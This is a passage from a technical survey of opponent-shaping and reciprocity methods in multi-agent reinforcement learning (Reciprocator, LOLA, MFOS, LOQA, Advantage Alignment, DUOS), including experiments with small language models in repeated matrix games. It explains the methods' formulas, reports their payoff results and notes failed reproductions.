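Lerer and Peysakhovich then let the partner learn, as Littman and Stone had done in matrix games. The partner was a neural network trained to maximise its own reward. Over 20 runs, it learned to exploit an agent that always cooperated, to play selfishly with a selfish agent, and to cooperate with an agent that used approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

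The network's input contained only the positions of the players and coins, so it did not directly show whether a punishment period was under way. The network probably learned anyway because its updates credited each action with all the discounted rewards that followed. The losses from a punishment therefore counted against the theft that provoked it, much as they did for Crandall and Goodrich's learner, which averaged its rewards over two rounds.

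The rule requires a simulator of the game and knowledge of the partner's rewards. In *The Imitation Game*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tried to do without both. Their "imitator" estimates how much each of its partner's actions raises or lowers its own expected return, and earns a bonus for matching the partner's recent "niceness". Selfish learners cooperated more alongside imitators, including in five-player games about a shared resource and a public good. In the Coin Game, however, the imitators didn't produce the perfect cooperation that the planning methods had achieved. Eccles and colleagues suspected that the imitators' reciprocity was harder for the learner to recognise.

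### Reciprocators

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, also used a bonus to make an agent reciprocate. Their agent, the Reciprocator, starts by estimating value influence, the effect of one player's action on the other's expected return:

influence of i on j = Q-value for j of what both players did − average Q-value for j over the actions i usually takes

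The second term is a baseline that estimates what j could have expected if i had behaved as usual and j had still made the same move.

The Reciprocator then keeps a running balance between itself and its partner:

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the partner

The subtraction lets the Reciprocator settle a debt, so that it doesn't go on rewarding or punishing the same behaviour indefinitely. Its bonus in each round is the product

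bonus = old balance × Reciprocator's influence on the partner

The bonus is positive if the Reciprocator helps a partner that has a positive balance or harms one that has a negative balance.

In an example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, only immediate payoffs count and each player usually cooperates half the time. In the first round, the partner cooperates and the Reciprocator defects. The Reciprocator gets 5, while a defector expects 3 on average, so the partner's influence on the Reciprocator is +2. The partner gets 0, while a cooperator expects 1.5 on average, so the Reciprocator's influence on the partner is −1.5. The balance rises from 0 to 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

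If the partner cooperates again in the next round, cooperating gives the Reciprocator a bonus of 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25, and defecting gives it −5.25. With the payoffs added, cooperating is worth 8.25 and defecting is worth −0.25. If the partner had defected on a cooperating Reciprocator in the first round, the balance would have been −3.5, and the bonus would have favoured defecting.

The Reciprocator adds the bonus, multiplied by a chosen weight, to its ordinary reward and trains with a standard policy-gradient method. It must observe the partner's rewards but doesn't need to know how the partner learns. It updates its baselines from stored episodes rather than only the latest one. Otherwise a partner could make its defections seem normal by repeating them.

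#### How ordinary learners responded

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators against "naive learners", which use policy gradients to raise their own payoff and treat the other player as part of the environment. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. The comparison included LOLA, which anticipates the opponent's next learning step, and MFOS, a meta-learning method that learns from many complete training runs of its opponent.

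| Naive learner's partner | Naive learner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.52 | −1.30 |
| MFOS | −1.88 | −0.65 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 |

Only the Reciprocator brought the naive learner close to full cooperation. MFOS earned more for itself, but the learner did little better than it would have under mutual defection. Against a Reciprocator, MFOS scored only slightly higher, averaging −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06.

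In these matches, the players learned from the exact solution of the game. When they learned from sampled rounds instead, the Reciprocator cycled between cooperation and exploitation. The bonus first led it to learn something like tit-for-tat, and the naive learner began to cooperate. But once the learner cooperates almost all the time, its cooperation has little measured influence, because the Reciprocator already expects it. In the example above, cooperating with a cooperative Reciprocator counts as +1.5 if the learner usually cooperates half the time, but only +0.15 if it cooperates 95 per cent of the time.

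As the bonus shrinks, the ordinary reward outweighs it and the Reciprocator starts to exploit the learner. This harms a partner that still has a positive balance, so the bonus turns negative. The learner also begins to defect more, which makes its moves less predictable and its influence larger again. Both changes lead the Reciprocator to cooperate again. A fixed tit-for-tat player would not cycle this way, because its rule doesn't depend on its rewards.

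In the Coin Game, a naive learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to prefer its own coins, and both players earned positive rewards. Against MFOS, the learner collected far fewer coins because MFOS reached them first. Two Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with a reported 2 for LOLA players that had to model each other's strategies.

Later tests raise doubts about how reliable these results are. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect on a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma in all eight runs with Zhou and colleagues' released code, but in none of eight with the formula printed in Zhou and colleagues' paper. The equations above may therefore not be exactly the ones that produced the published results. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the naive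 learner averaged 1.93 against a Reciprocator and the Reciprocator averaged 1.08, both far below the 3 points each earns for mutual cooperation. However, the conditions differed from those of the original experiments, because the tournament covered only the first 50 matches of each pairing and its naive learner took large learning steps.

None of these partners was a Q-learner. Policy-gradient learners adjust the probabilities of their moves directly. The best response to a fixed rule doesn't depend on how the partner learns, so the two-state solution for tit-for-tat still applies to a patient policy-gradient learner that remembers its last move. The convergence theorem and learning-time estimates for Q-learning don't apply. Once a policy-gradient learner gives one move a probability close to 1, it rarely tries the other, whereas a Q-learner with a constant exploration rate keeps trying both.

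### Methods that model the opponent's learning

A Reciprocator reacts to what its partner has done. Opponent shaping began with a different idea, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), or LOLA for short. An ordinary learner improves its strategy against the opponent's present strategy. A LOLA player improves it against the strategy the opponent will have after its next update, and takes into account that its own strategy affects that update. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two strategies and V₁ is the player's expected return, it maximises

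V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is a step in the direction that most increases the opponent's own return against θ₁.

The donation game shows why this favours reciprocity. Let b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose a player cooperates half the time whatever the learner does, so p = q = 0.5. The learner also cooperates in half of all rounds. If the player raises p to 0.6, its average payoff falls from 1 to 0.95, because it cooperates more often and gets nothing extra in return, so an ordinary learner in the player's position would not make the change.

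But the change affects the learner's next step. The slope of the learner's payoff with respect to its cooperation rate is 3(p − q) − 1, which is −1 at p = 0.5 and −0.7 at p = 0.6. If the learner moves by a tenth of this slope, its cooperation rate falls to 0.40 with p = 0.5 but only to 0.43 with p = 0.6. The player then earns 0.70 with p = 0.5 and about 0.75 with p = 0.6, so a LOLA player would raise p.

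*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that LOLA players learn a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, a LOLA player needs the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule to calculate the opponent's step. It can estimate the parameters from the opponent's moves, but Zhou and colleagues report that this version performed much worse. They add that modern learners are hard to model because they adjust their step sizes and reuse old experience. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA also assumes the opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong for any other kind of opponent. For example, two LOLA players each expect to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

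Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS) needs no model of the opponent's learning rule. It treats each episode as one move in a larger game, in which the opponent's strategy changes between moves. It learns by trial and error which sequence of its own strategies earns the most over the opponent's entire training. Optimising over this long period helps it exploit naive learners, but it must first practise on thousands of training runs in which it can reset the opponent to its starting point. Zhou and colleagues consider that unrealistic when the players' interests conflict.

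#### Influencing the opponent's Q-values

The method closest to the original question is *LOQA*, or Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024). It assumes that the opponent chooses its actions by applying a softmax with temperature 1 to its Q-values. A player can change those Q-values by rewarding or punishing the opponent's actions, as tit-for-tat does. LOQA estimates this effect from sampled games and includes it in the player's policy-gradient update.

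LOQA needs the opponent's Q-values, or an estimate of them from the opponent's rewards, but it doesn't simulate the opponent's learning steps. The Q-values are those under the players' current strategies, so the assumed opponent learns more like Expected SARSA than standard Q-learning.

In the prisoner's dilemma, LOQA learned a strategy similar to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, two LOQA players averaged 0.3 points a step, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. LOQA lost only 0.05 a step to a player that always defected, and it trained in two hours, while an improved version of LOLA needed eight. But Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA against copies of itself and then tested the finished policies. They didn't test it on an independent Q-learner, and, as Zhou and colleagues note, their experiments don't show whether LOQA can steer a different kind of learner during training.

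Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified the approach further. An advantage is the amount by which the outcome of an action exceeds what a player expected in that situation. Where an ordinary policy-gradient learner reinforces an action according to its own advantage A₁, an Advantage Alignment player uses

A₁ now + βγ × (discounted sum of its past A₁) × (opponent's advantage A₂ now)

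where β sets the strength of the shaping term. If the player has done better than expected so far, this term reinforces actions that help the opponent. If it has done worse, the term reinforces actions that harm the opponent. Like the Reciprocator's bonus, it multiplies a record of the past by the present effect on the other player. Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the updates of LOLA and LOQA contain a similar product.

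Advantage Alignment needs estimates of both players' advantages, and therefore of their rewards. On average over ten runs of the prisoner's dilemma, it also learned something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues proved that the shaping term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it would not push two players that have settled on permanent defection towards cooperation.

Advantage Alignment also works with more than two players. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. They first made spending on mitigation 70 times as effective, because the original settings did not produce a social dilemma. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then produced greater total wealth than the standard learners used for comparison.

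Lee and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the tit-for-tat results of either method. LOQA succeeded in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of the three runs with the settings in the released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, although Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it because nobody had released the code for that experiment.

### Language models that shape other language models

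*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied these ideas to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chose its move by producing a single token, such as C or D. The ordinary learner saw the rules and the previous round, and updated its parameters after every 20-round episode to increase its own payoff.

The other model, the shaper, played a trial of five episodes before each of its own updates. It also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred in the trial. Since it learned from its total payoff over the trial, it could learn to play in ways that paid off only after the opponent had updated. The table gives average payoffs after training:

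| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a higher payoff to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In matching pennies, one player wins what the other loses. In the stag hunt and assurance games, both players do best if they both cooperate, but cooperating alone is risky.

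In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, shaping led to exploitation. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply to a level at which its opponent still cooperated, and finally cooperated even less. This resembles the plan of teaching a learner to cooperate and then exploiting it, but the shaper discovered this strategy through training. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with opponents that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. The shaper averaged at least 3.95 in each case. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play didn't have the same effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

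The opponent earned 0.10, when always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1, so it had clearly not learned a best response. Perhaps it had become so likely to cooperate that it almost never tried defecting. A Q-learner that keeps exploring would probably abandon cooperation if it earned so little. The payoffs also come from games played after training, when the opponent could no longer adapt.

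The same method led to cooperation when cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff. In the stag hunt, 90 per cent of pairs of ordinary learners settled on the safe but worse outcome, whereas every pair with a shaper reached the better one. The modified prisoner's dilemma changed payoffs only for the shaper, but the shaper's opponent also learned to cooperate and received almost three times as much as before.

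These experiments used one small model and fixed moves. Language models that can negotiate, promise or threaten in words might influence each other quite differently.

### A learned rule for updating the strategy

Lee and colleagues used training to find the update rule itself. In their method, DUOS, a neural network takes the record of each match as input and computes how to change the player's probability of cooperating in each state. The states are the start of the match and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In use, the network receives the player's payoffs and strategy and both players' moves, but not the opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning rule.

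Training this network requires access to opponents. Lee and colleagues trained it over lifetimes of 100 matches to maximise the player's total return. At first, 40 per cent of the training weight went to matches against copies of the network, 40 per cent to matches against naive learners, and the rest to matches against opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They later added opponents trained to exploit it.

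In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS exploited naive learners. To find out whether its final strategy was enough to produce this result, Lee and colleagues also ran the same matches with that strategy fixed from the start:

| Result over 50 matches | DUOS keeps updating | Final strategy fixed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
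| DUOS's average payoff | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Naive learner's average payoff | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The exploitation, unlike steering with a fixed rule, thus depended on how DUOS changed its strategy as the learner changed. The naive learner also differed from a Q-learner in that it received DUOS's exact strategy after every match and calculated which small change to its own strategy would most improve its payoff, so it did not need to explore.

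When DUOS played a copy of itself, both players cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds overall and 99.8 per cent towards the end. This is probably because training credited both copies with their average payoff when they played each other. DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, 2.18, even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings.

DUOS did not learn to shape opponents in the Coin Game. The game has too many states for DUOS to adjust separately, so the network could only scale or reverse the updates of an ordinary policy-gradient learner, and it learned to leave them almost unchanged. DUOS finished third of five, behind MFOS and a related method.
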